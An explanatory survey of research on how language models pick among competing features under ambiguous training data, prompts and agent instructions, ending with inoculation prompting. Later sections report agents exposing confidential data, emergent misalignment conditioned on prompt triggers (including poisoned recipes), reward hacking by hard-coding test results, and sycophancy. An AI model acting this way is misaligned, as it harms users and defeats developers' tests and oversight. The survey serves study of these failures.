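Group labels, marked pictures and a person's choice between classifiers give a model the missing information separately for each task. Developers would need them less if models already tended to use the features that people usually mean. McCoy and colleagues suggested that pretraining could teach a language model to do this, although nearly all of their 100 copies of BERT tended to rely on word overlap.

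Researchers measure such a tendency the way Scimeca and colleagues did for colour and shape, with an ambiguous training set followed by disambiguating examples. Researchers who study language learning call this a "poverty of the stimulus" design, because the training examples contain too little information to settle which rule is right.

### Grammar against surface features

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang et al., 2020) introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which contains 20 ambiguous tasks of this kind. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. Detecting a linguistic feature takes some knowledge of grammar, while a surface feature is visible in the string of words.

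| Linguistic features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| The main verb ends in "-ing" | The sentence contains "the" |
| The sentence has an adjective | The sentence begins with "the" |
| The sentence has an irregular past-tense verb | "The" comes before "a" |
| Sue is "eager to sleep" (she does the wanting), not "likely to sleep" | The sentence is longer than a set number of words |
| | The Sentence Is in Title Case |

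One task pairs a rule about the form of the main verb with a rule about the word "the". Its training set gives label 1 to "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" and label 0 to "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase". Either rule fits these labels, because the first sentence has both a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the", while the second has neither. The test set includes "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children", which has a main verb ending in "-ing" but no "the". The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences, so a model cannot succeed by recognising a familiar sentence frame.

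Warstadt and colleagues summarise a model's answers in a *linguistic bias score*, which is the Matthews correlation between its predictions and the labels that the linguistic rule would give:

$$\mathrm{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and TN count the 1s and 0s that agree with the linguistic rule, and FP and FN count the 1s and 0s that don't. Since the two rules disagree on every test sentence, a model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1 and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. If a model gives both labels equally often, the score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of its answers that follow the linguistic rule. In that case, a score of 0.5 means that three out of four answers follow the linguistic rule.

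### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model could score −1 because it cannot detect the linguistic feature. Warstadt and colleagues therefore added nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which only that feature predicts the label. They left out the results of any model that scored below 0.7 on the relevant controls.

They ran the tests on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They pretrained 12 copies from scratch on Wikipedia articles and online books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public version, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. Across the models, settings and tasks, they did 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

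Most of the models, including those pretrained on very little text, did almost perfectly on most of the controls. The exceptions were the controls for adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. But on the ambiguous tasks, every model pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface feature. Only the 30-billion-word model showed a consistent linguistic bias, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. A model pretrained on a million words can thus detect whether the main verb ends in "-ing", but it needs more than a thousand times as much text before it tends to classify sentences that way when a surface rule also fits.

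This result in language resembles what Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds, where networks that could recognise the bird still classified many pictures by the background. It also supports McCoy and colleagues' guess that BERT knew enough syntax for HANS but did not use it. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion tokens, more than the models that followed surface features and fewer than the one that often didn't. Warstadt and colleagues add that entailment depends on syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world, so models probably need more data to prefer it than to prefer any feature in MSGS.

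The choice also depended on the surface feature. Most models did not use sentence length even when it matched every label, but they relied on title case much more than on the linguistic feature. Results for the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" fell in between. Only the model trained on 30 billion words usually relied on the linguistic feature rather than the presence of "the".

### How many exceptions are enough

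Real training sets usually contain a few examples that break the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues imitated this by replacing 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences whose labels fit the linguistic rule but not the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
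| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Roughly even with none |

The change from one rule to the other was fairly sudden. In the task that set irregular verbs against title case, the model pretrained on 30 billion words needed only 10 disambiguating sentences to switch, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The model pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never learned the verb rule. More pretraining thus makes each disambiguating example more effective, so the same hundred examples may fix one model but not another.

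Models can also gain a linguistic bias without training on more text. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for language models trained on small amounts of text, used MSGS as one of its tests. Most scores were negative, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), but two entries had clearly positive averages and sometimes beat Llama 2, a much larger model from Meta. The organisers attribute such gains to changes in architecture and to carefully ordered training material. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) lists the official results, in which the best entries trained on 100 million words scored 58.0 and 47.2 out of 100. The model that scored 47.2 still scored 29.4 when trained on a tenth of the text, while another entry fell from 27.7 to −9.7.

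### Sixteen examples in a prompt

All these models learned their task through changes to their weights. Larger language models can also learn a task through *in-context learning*, in which they pick it up from a few labelled examples in the prompt and their weights stay the same. A prompt can hold far fewer examples than a training set, so more rules fit the examples. If the examples labelled 1 are favourable film reviews and those labelled 0 are unfavourable restaurant reviews, the label could stand for the opinion or for the subject.

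Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 sixteen ambiguous examples and tested them on 1,200 texts where the two features disagreed. One version was the base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. The other had further training to follow instructions. The researchers took tasks from existing datasets and set the standard label of each (sentiment, toxicity, entailment or the answer to a yes-or-no question) against alternatives such as length, punctuation, topic and capital letters. For a feature h, they measured the share of test texts on which the model f gave the label that h would give:

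$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The scores for the two competing features add up to 100%. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every competing feature, and neither had a clear preference on toxic comments. The models differed on tasks with pairs of texts. The table gives the share of MultiNLI answers that followed the alternative feature instead of entailment.

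| Alternative to entailment | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |

The base model sorted texts into government documents and fiction, which was not exactly wrong, since its examples fitted that rule perfectly and the prompt didn't mention entailment. The instruction-tuned model was better at inferring the task MultiNLI's makers intended, possibly because its extra training had included similar tasks. That helps users who want the standard task but hinders those who want something else.

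Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature or the other. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "positive" and "negative", described the intended feature in an instruction, or attached a one-line explanation to every example. For comparison, they replaced half of the examples with disambiguating ones. The next table gives the average share of answers that followed the intended feature. The two columns for the standard label exclude the sentiment tasks, where the models had little room to improve.

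| Change to the prompt | Base model, standard label intended | Instruction-tuned, standard label intended | Base model, alternative intended | Instruction-tuned, alternative intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
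| Disambiguating examples | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

An instruction had almost no effect on the base model. It helped the instruction-tuned model slightly more than replacing eight of the sixteen examples did. Explicit specification therefore works only if the model has learned to use it.

The results also varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. Label words such as "government" and "fiction" raised the instruction-tuned model's use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. An instruction to use word overlap, the shortcut that HANS was built to expose, lowered the use of overlap from 39.2% to 35.4%. Si and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get models to use features unrelated to meaning with any of these methods.

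The last row of the table would be surprising if the models learned from the examples as a classifier does. Once half of the examples contradict the unintended feature, that feature predicts the labels no better than chance. In MSGS, a fine-tuned model often changed rules when only 1% of its training examples contradicted the unintended one. Yet when half of the examples in the prompt contradicted the unintended feature, the instruction-tuned model still followed it in nearly half of its answers when the alternative was intended. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may partly consist of recognising a familiar task, and depend less on how the inputs and labels are related.

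### Instructions and examples in AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people as well as with each other, whereas Si and colleagues compared only models. Its benchmark, AmbiBench, uses short sentences that each contain two features. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" has a human rather than an animal subject and an indoor rather than an outdoor location. Another set of sentences pairs the gender of a pronoun with whether a religious leader is mentioned, and a third pairs the presence of a proper noun with the presence of a negation. The task is to answer X or Y according to one of the two features.

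In one experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences and had to label a third. Either of two features could explain the first two labels, but the features implied different labels for the third sentence. Half of the prompts included an instruction that named the intended feature, for example to answer X if the sentence mentions an animal. The other half replaced the feature in that instruction with the words "category withheld". Each model received 720 prompts of each kind.

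When the instruction named the feature, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks, and two of OpenAI's largest models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. When the instruction didn't name it, most people and models scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing, except that people scored 100% on the negation task. They apparently assumed that the word "not" was the relevant feature, an inductive bias that the models did not share.

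The other experiment withheld the feature throughout and supplied up to 20 examples, with the right answer after each one. Here the two features varied independently. The first example shows which letter goes with each feature if that feature is the one that counts. Every later example has an even chance of fitting both rules, so the chance that both survive n examples is

$$P(\text{both rules still fit}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

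The chance that the examples still fit both rules is 50% after two examples, about 6% after five and 0.2% after ten. Tamkin and colleagues based a *Bayesian oracle* on this probability. The oracle is an ideal learner that guesses until the examples eliminate one rule, then answers perfectly. Its accuracy after five examples is about 97%.

All the models and the 96 human participants scored well below the oracle. text-davinci-002 clearly did better than the participants, who did about as well as two models that had no training on human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since 20 nearly identical sentences are tiring and the participants were one sample of online workers.

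### Why size and feedback training both mattered

The successful models were large and had also been trained on human feedback, in which people write or rate answers and the model learns from them. Neither size nor feedback training was enough alone, since the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), handled instructions poorly, as did smaller models with feedback training. When the models were given only examples, feedback training helped the largest model a great deal but made a smaller one, Curie, worse. Without feedback training, Curie did better than the largest model, which was 26 times its size. OpenAI had not published the sizes or full training data of the feedback-trained models, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of size and feedback training.

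It was still unclear why training a model to follow instructions would help it work out a rule that the instruction leaves out. OpenAI had reported that some of its feedback data combined instructions with several examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of those prompts were ambiguous, and that the model had learned from them how to use examples to resolve ambiguity.

Fine-tuning the original GPT-3 on just 272 AmbiBench prompts from four of the tasks closed its gap with text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks and put it ahead over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on control prompts, which had the same format but varied only one feature at a time and so contained no ambiguity, gave no improvement. The new tasks used features that had never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had learned something more general than which feature to prefer. However, the sentences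 were very similar in form, and only two features competed at a time.

A model could do the task without being able to name it. After showing the two best models 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked them what the withheld category was. The models sometimes named religious leaders and proper nouns correctly but mostly failed on the other features, so a user could not have reliably checked their interpretation by asking for it.

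Such ambiguities can be hard to notice in ordinary use, because a user might check only that a command runs. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that create storage space on Amazon's servers. Both were for people with Japanese names, and both placed the storage in Japan. For a new person with a White American name, the model chose another region far more often than for someone with a Greek or Indian name. Adding one example of someone with the same background as the new person, again with storage in Japan, nearly eliminated the problem.

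The choice of examples still matters for newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters on tasks such as linking a company to its founder. Examples that identified a single rule gave higher accuracy than the same number of ambiguous ones, and this advantage generally grew as prompts got longer.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

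People now give the successors of the GPT-3 models much longer tasks. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its user may give it no examples, only an instruction that leaves out a detail. The agent can look for the missing detail, guess it, or ask the user.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. In one original task, for example, the agent has to calculate each employee's earnings from attendance data and salary rates. The altered version leaves out the calculation but still requests a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column. The researchers made 285 such versions and tested models on them with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model, which knew the full task, played the user. The table gives the average share of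 tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The drop is as large as it is partly because Pu and colleagues deliberately included many versions on which agents had always failed in trials. The trials are more informative. Of 233 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash always succeeded on 15, sometimes succeeded on 54, and always failed on 146. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks. The researchers had aimed to alter details that were important and hard to guess, so this is a severe test of inference. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" did more harm than deleting it. The researchers suggest that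 vague wording leads agents to make a confident assumption, while a gap is easier to notice.

Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its tool-use runs and 81% of its code-repair runs, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its tool-use runs and none of its code-repair runs. On code repair, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and did not improve, but it had reached 79% without help. Pu and colleagues used a language model to judge the questions, and it flagged unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions.

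The wording of the prompt also changed how often the model asked questions. In 300 tool-use runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions with the standard prompt, 266 when told that the user was there and waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Its work was also worse for the busy executive, where being able to ask raised the average score for partial progress by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 23.3 under the standard prompt.

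### Missing goals and missing constraints

Whether an agent asks also depends on what is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. They tested five models, including versions of DeepSeek V4 from summer 2026, in four *harnesses* (the software that manages an agent's tools and memory). Each model attempted every version, including the complete one, three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the original task and respects all its original constraints.

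| Version of the task | Completed | Completed within the constraints | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

With complete instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of the tasks and nearly always kept to the constraints. The low scores for missing goals need careful interpretation. In one task, the full instruction is to count the lines in a file, but the version without a goal only names the file, with no indication that the user wants a line count. Asking was the sensible response, but nobody answered, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as incomplete.

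To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here J is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the agent asked a question, and F is its success rate on the complete task. By this estimate, the success rate with a missing goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing constraints it would rise from 0% to only 3.2%, because agents hardly ever asked. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that one question is enough to get everything the user left out.

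The score of zero is also harsher than it looks, because an agent can fail for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. In a scheduling task, the full instruction forbids the agent to open certain confidential records. The version without constraints drops the ban, removes the warnings from the tools' descriptions, and tells the agent to use any validation material that "appears useful". Breaking the missing rule could still have serious consequences in a real workplace. In 119 of 141 runs of this kind, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness completed the task but exposed secret or internal data in the process.

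An agent is likely to notice a missing goal because it cannot proceed without one. When a constraint is missing, the task still looks complete and the agent can finish it, much as a developer may have no reason to suspect the background in Waterbirds. Users therefore most need to be explicit about constraints, which agents are least likely to ask for. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted actions and data access first.

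How often agents asked depended on the harness as well as the model. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied 69 groups of tasks that involve running and maintaining software. It found that agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Signs of how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

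Developers can also train agents to ask clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompts alone were not enough in their experiments, because models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. A separate reward depends on whether the original query was ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked about 85.6% of underspecified instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time, across complete and incomplete instructions. Like the 272 prompts that Tamkin and colleagues used, this training gives a model practice with ambiguity. However, Li and colleagues' method requires training data in which ambiguous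 queries are already labelled, so that the model can be rewarded for recognising them.

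## Naming a feature in the training prompt

An instruction can resolve an ambiguity while someone is using a model, as it did for the best models on AmbiBench. Developers can also put such instructions in the training data. Each example used to fine-tune a language model consists of a prompt and an answer, and changing the prompts is usually cheaper than collecting better answers. A sentence added to the prompt can name the feature that should decide the answer, or name one that should not and ask the model to use it anyway.

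### Contests between text features

A 2026 study of 37 text features first measured what a model learns when the training prompt has no sentence naming a feature. In its main example, a developer wants a classifier that separates code from prose, but all the code in the training set happens to be in Spanish and all the prose in English. The training set therefore covers only two of the four possible combinations of text type and language.

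| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training set, label X | Test set |
| English | Test set | Training set, label Y |

The training set labels Spanish code X and English prose Y. A classifier that learns from it to recognise code will label English code X and Spanish prose Y, while one that learns to recognise Spanish will do the opposite. A language model fine-tuned on this training set labelled text by its language.

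They then built 663 such grids from their list of features. Some features were surface marks, such as capital letters or a planted nonsense word. Others concerned style, such as hedging, or content, such as lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They trained on each grid twice, once with Spanish code against English prose and once with English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with downloadable weights. A larger model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both labels.

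The study compared two kinds of classifier. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model until it answers X or Y correctly. A *linear probe* leaves the model unchanged and uses its *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it reads a passage. The probe chooses a label from a weighted sum of these numbers, just as the last layer that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained did.

To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers averaged the log-odds of the two labels over the test passages. They found that they could give each feature a single strength s, so that the difference in strength approximates the score:

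$$D(A,B) = \text{mean of } \ln\frac{P(\text{label that fits } A)}{P(\text{label that fits } B)} \approx s_A - s_B$$

The gap between two features' strengths predicts which one wins, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game the players have never played. To test this, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted the missing result. They picked the right winner for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Which feature wins therefore depends mostly on each feature's own strength, although there were exceptions. For example, after training on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the model sorted by mood, but after training on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it sorted by confidence.

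The strongest features included language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout a passage, while the weakest included lying, sycophancy and harmful advice. In one test of tone against truth, all the emotional passages in the training set were false and all the flat ones were true. The researchers then gave the classifier a flat passage full of absurd claims, including that an Emperor Neptune VII installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides. It chose the label that flat passages had in training, at odds of about 270 to 1. This is a concern for developers who train classifiers to catch lies, because the classifier could learn almost any accidental difference in style instead. In a model with 27 billion parameters, all these features were stronger in fine-tuning, especially harmful advice.

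Counterexamples helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training set, which agrees with Qiao and Low's formula. With a whole third cell added, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier handled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically where the features differed greatly in strength, and most of those failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

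### Naming the intended feature

The researchers then changed only the prompt, keeping the same passages and labels. They replaced a neutral question about categories X and Y with an instruction to classify by one named feature, such as how many specific figures a passage contains, and to ignore everything else. Both features still fitted every training label, so the instruction could only affect which rule the model learned.

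Naming a feature in the training prompt moved fine-tuned classifiers' answers towards that feature in the large majority of contests, including most of those where it had been losing. For some of the strongest features, naming moved answers away, perhaps because these features had little left to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying.

The probes' results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage. The researchers conclude that naming a feature changes the model's answer but not how it represents the text. The instruction therefore gives almost no benefit to a probe that uses that representation.

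AI agents wrote and ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the machine-written passages, which they only spot-checked. The ranking of features deserves more confidence than the result of any single contest, because it was similar in four other models from several developers.

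### Training a model to focus or ignore

A model can also be trained to follow instructions about which features to use or ignore. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) introduced Focus Instruction Tuning in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. Each training prompt contains the usual task and, in most cases, an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore one, or do both. The target answer changes with the instruction.

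For one experiment, Lamb and colleagues took sentence pairs from MultiNLI in three genres (government documents, fiction and travel writing) and tied each genre to one of the three labels. Suppose they tied government documents to "contradiction". A government pair whose first sentence entails the second would then have these targets:

| Instruction | Target answer |
|---|---|
| None | Entailment |
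| Focus on the relation between the sentences | Entailment |
| Ignore the genre | Entailment |
| Focus on the genre | Contradiction |
| Focus on the genre and ignore the relation | Contradiction |

In general, the target is the true label y unless the instruction is to focus on the spurious feature, in which case it is y_s, the label tied to that feature's value. Training then minimises the usual loss for predicting the target:

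$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{focus}} \mid I, I_{\text{focus}}, x)\right]$$

Here x is the sentence pair, I is the ordinary task instruction, and I_focus is the instruction about features. The same pair can appear with different targets, so a model that does not use I_focus cannot fit the data.

Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters learned to switch between relation and genre with high accuracy. They did much better than the same models with four worked examples in the prompt. Lamb and colleagues also compared them with models trained on the same targets without the focus instructions, but this comparison is weak because nothing in those models' input indicates which target applies.

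The more informative tests used three genres that had not appeared in training. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the instruction was to focus on the relation or ignore the genre. It was low when the instruction was to focus on the genre, because the models had never learned which label went with, say, a face-to-face conversation. The method did better on BBQ, a set of questions in which a stereotype suggests an answer. For example, one passage describes a man and a woman at an engineering interview, and the question is who asked about a technical matter. Lamb and colleagues trained on six kinds of social bias and tested on three others, and the method worked about equally well on both. A pretrained model already knows many stereotypes, so it can work out the stereotyped answer and avoid it, but it has no prior knowledge of an arbitrary link between a genre and a label.

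Focus Instruction Tuning needs more information than an ordinary dataset contains. Someone has to list the spurious features, record their values and decide which answer each value implies. In the genre experiment, Lamb and colleagues also balanced the training set so that genre did not predict the true label. The method is therefore better suited to preparing a model for later instructions than to fixing a dataset in which two features always coincide.

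### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, fine-tune on the original answers, and drop the request when people use the model. The method doesn't require new answers or balanced data. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews.

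Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned to predict a review's sentiment on a scale from 0 to 4. The training set included only reviews that mentioned ambiance and scored 3 or 4, or that didn't mention it and scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, so the model could use the list to tell whether the score was in the higher or lower group. It still needed the review's text to predict the exact score. The test set reversed the link between ambiance and sentiment, so relying on ambiance lowered accuracy.

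For the inoculated version, Wichers and colleagues added a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left the reviews and scores unchanged and removed the sentence for the test. The best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious link. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training with a test prompt saying that any category can have any score. Sentences that made the same claim about food or shoe size worked much less well, so the content mattered. The method also did better than the alternatives in a second version, where food was the clue and the prompts did not list the topics.

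Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had the same idea independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering. Naming one feature in the prompt separated it from the other, even though every training answer contained both.

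### Why a bad request might protect

Tan and colleagues propose that requesting a trait makes it less surprising to the model. If the prompt already leads the model to expect Spanish, a Spanish answer produces little error, so training has little to correct. The capitals are still unexpected, so training changes the model's general use of them. To test this, they first taught a model that a persona named Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish outright. A similar method with Alice, a persona who writes in capitals, worked less well.

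Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. They measure how strongly a model shows a trait when nobody asks for it, before and after training:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

T_data is the level of the trait in the training answers, and T_prompted is the level that the untrained model shows when it gets the request. The factor k is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the request. Suppose that the untrained model scores 10 out of 100 on the trait, the training answers score 90, and k is 1:

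| Training prompt | Untrained model's score with that prompt | Change from training | Final score without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | +80 | 90 |
| Weak request | 50 | +40 | 50 |
| Strong request | 90 | 0 | 10 |

A good inoculation prompt should therefore already bring out the trait in the untrained model, which a developer can check without a training run. In the restaurant experiment, Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how much each prompt made the untrained model rely on ambiance and the accuracy of the model trained with that prompt. This correlation comes from a small number of prompts, including neutral and irrelevant ones, so it partly reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. The correlations in three other experiments were lower, between 0.57 and 0.69.

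The formula also predicts side effects. Wichers and colleagues tried to teach a model empathy but not playfulness by asking for playful answers during training. The model learned neither, apparently because playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the request made both traits unsurprising. The same approach worked for teaching playfulness without brevity.

An earlier explanation was that the request turns misbehaviour into obedience, so the model never learns to act against its instructions. In a comment under the announcement *Inoculation prompting*, a project member rejects this and favours the view that the prompt makes the model's behaviour worse than that shown in the training answers. Later evidence supports that view. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait, and removed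 those weights afterwards. This also suppressed the trait, although no words had given the model permission.

Some results fit neither account well. One experiment trained Qwen 2 7B, a base model, on answers that cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. None of the inoculation prompts made the model cheat before this training, so by the formula they should have had no effect. They still reduced cheating, and much more than irrelevant instructions did. Three other prompts strongly elicited sycophancy but protected poorly against it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculated models seldom correct a user's wrong answer. A model may therefore stop praising mistakes without learning to point them out.

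### The prompt as a new spurious feature

Every inoculated example includes the same sentence, so the unwanted behaviour appears in training only when that sentence is present. The model can therefore learn to behave badly when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger could be the sentence's meaning, its form, or the mere presence of extra text before the question, and the training set doesn't determine which.

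The most direct evidence for such a rule is that the model still shows the trait when asked. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, could bring the trait back fairly easily. Wichers and colleagues tested six models and found that inoculation made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked. A user who types the inoculation sentence, or something close to it, can therefore undo much of the protection.

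A system prompt can trigger bad behaviour without asking for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Inoculated models passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment, but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if its meaning was harmless or the exact opposite. The effect was smaller but did not disappear when the model being trained had written the training answers itself, or when the answers included reasoning.

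Other methods besides inoculation have this problem. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes of which 20% were for fish, and every fish recipe contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful. When they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, even a mixture with 90% insecure code left under 0.4% of answers misaligned on the standard questions. With an instruction to format the answer as Python, 25% were misaligned. A standard test that contains none of the cues from training can miss this misalignment.

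The model may also tie what it learns to the exact prompts it saw, so that any fixed sentence would give some protection. In the formula, this would mean a small k for every trait, including the ones developers want. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites an analysis from earlier that year that attributes part of the effect to this. The analysis repeated seven published experiments and added irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In several of them, an irrelevant sentence reduced the unwanted trait, and in some the real inoculation prompt also suppressed the wanted trait. Rewording the request in thousands of ways brought back the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one too. The analysis could not determine how much of the effect was due to a fixed prompt, and most of its results came from single training runs.

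A fixed prompt cannot fully explain the protection. A prompt about shoe size protected the restaurant model much less well than one about ambiance, and Tan and colleagues found that a sentence that closely resembled a working prompt in wording but didn't mention faulty code gave no protection against emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares requests for the trait with placebo prompts in three models of 6.9 billion parameters. The requests protected better, and a strong one cut the rate of misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2 or 0.3%. Some protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt, which a simple on-off trigger would not explain.

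### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

All these experiments used answers that were already written. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. The model may find ways to earn a high score without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 report on Anthropic's own training runs, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 experiment in which inoculation only partially protected against reward hacking itself. These results are compatible because a model can keep exploiting the grader without becoming malicious elsewhere. Anthropic says it used inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview.

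In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for cheating can lead the model to try cheating more often, and the grader may then reward it. However, the prompt can be less specific. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while the fine-tuning experiments by Wichers and colleagues, including Mallen, needed precise ones. One plausible reason is that a model trained on its own answers wrote them after seeing the prompt, so whatever it did was already fairly likely given that prompt. Answers from another source may contain a kind of cheating that a vague prompt would not lead the model to expect.

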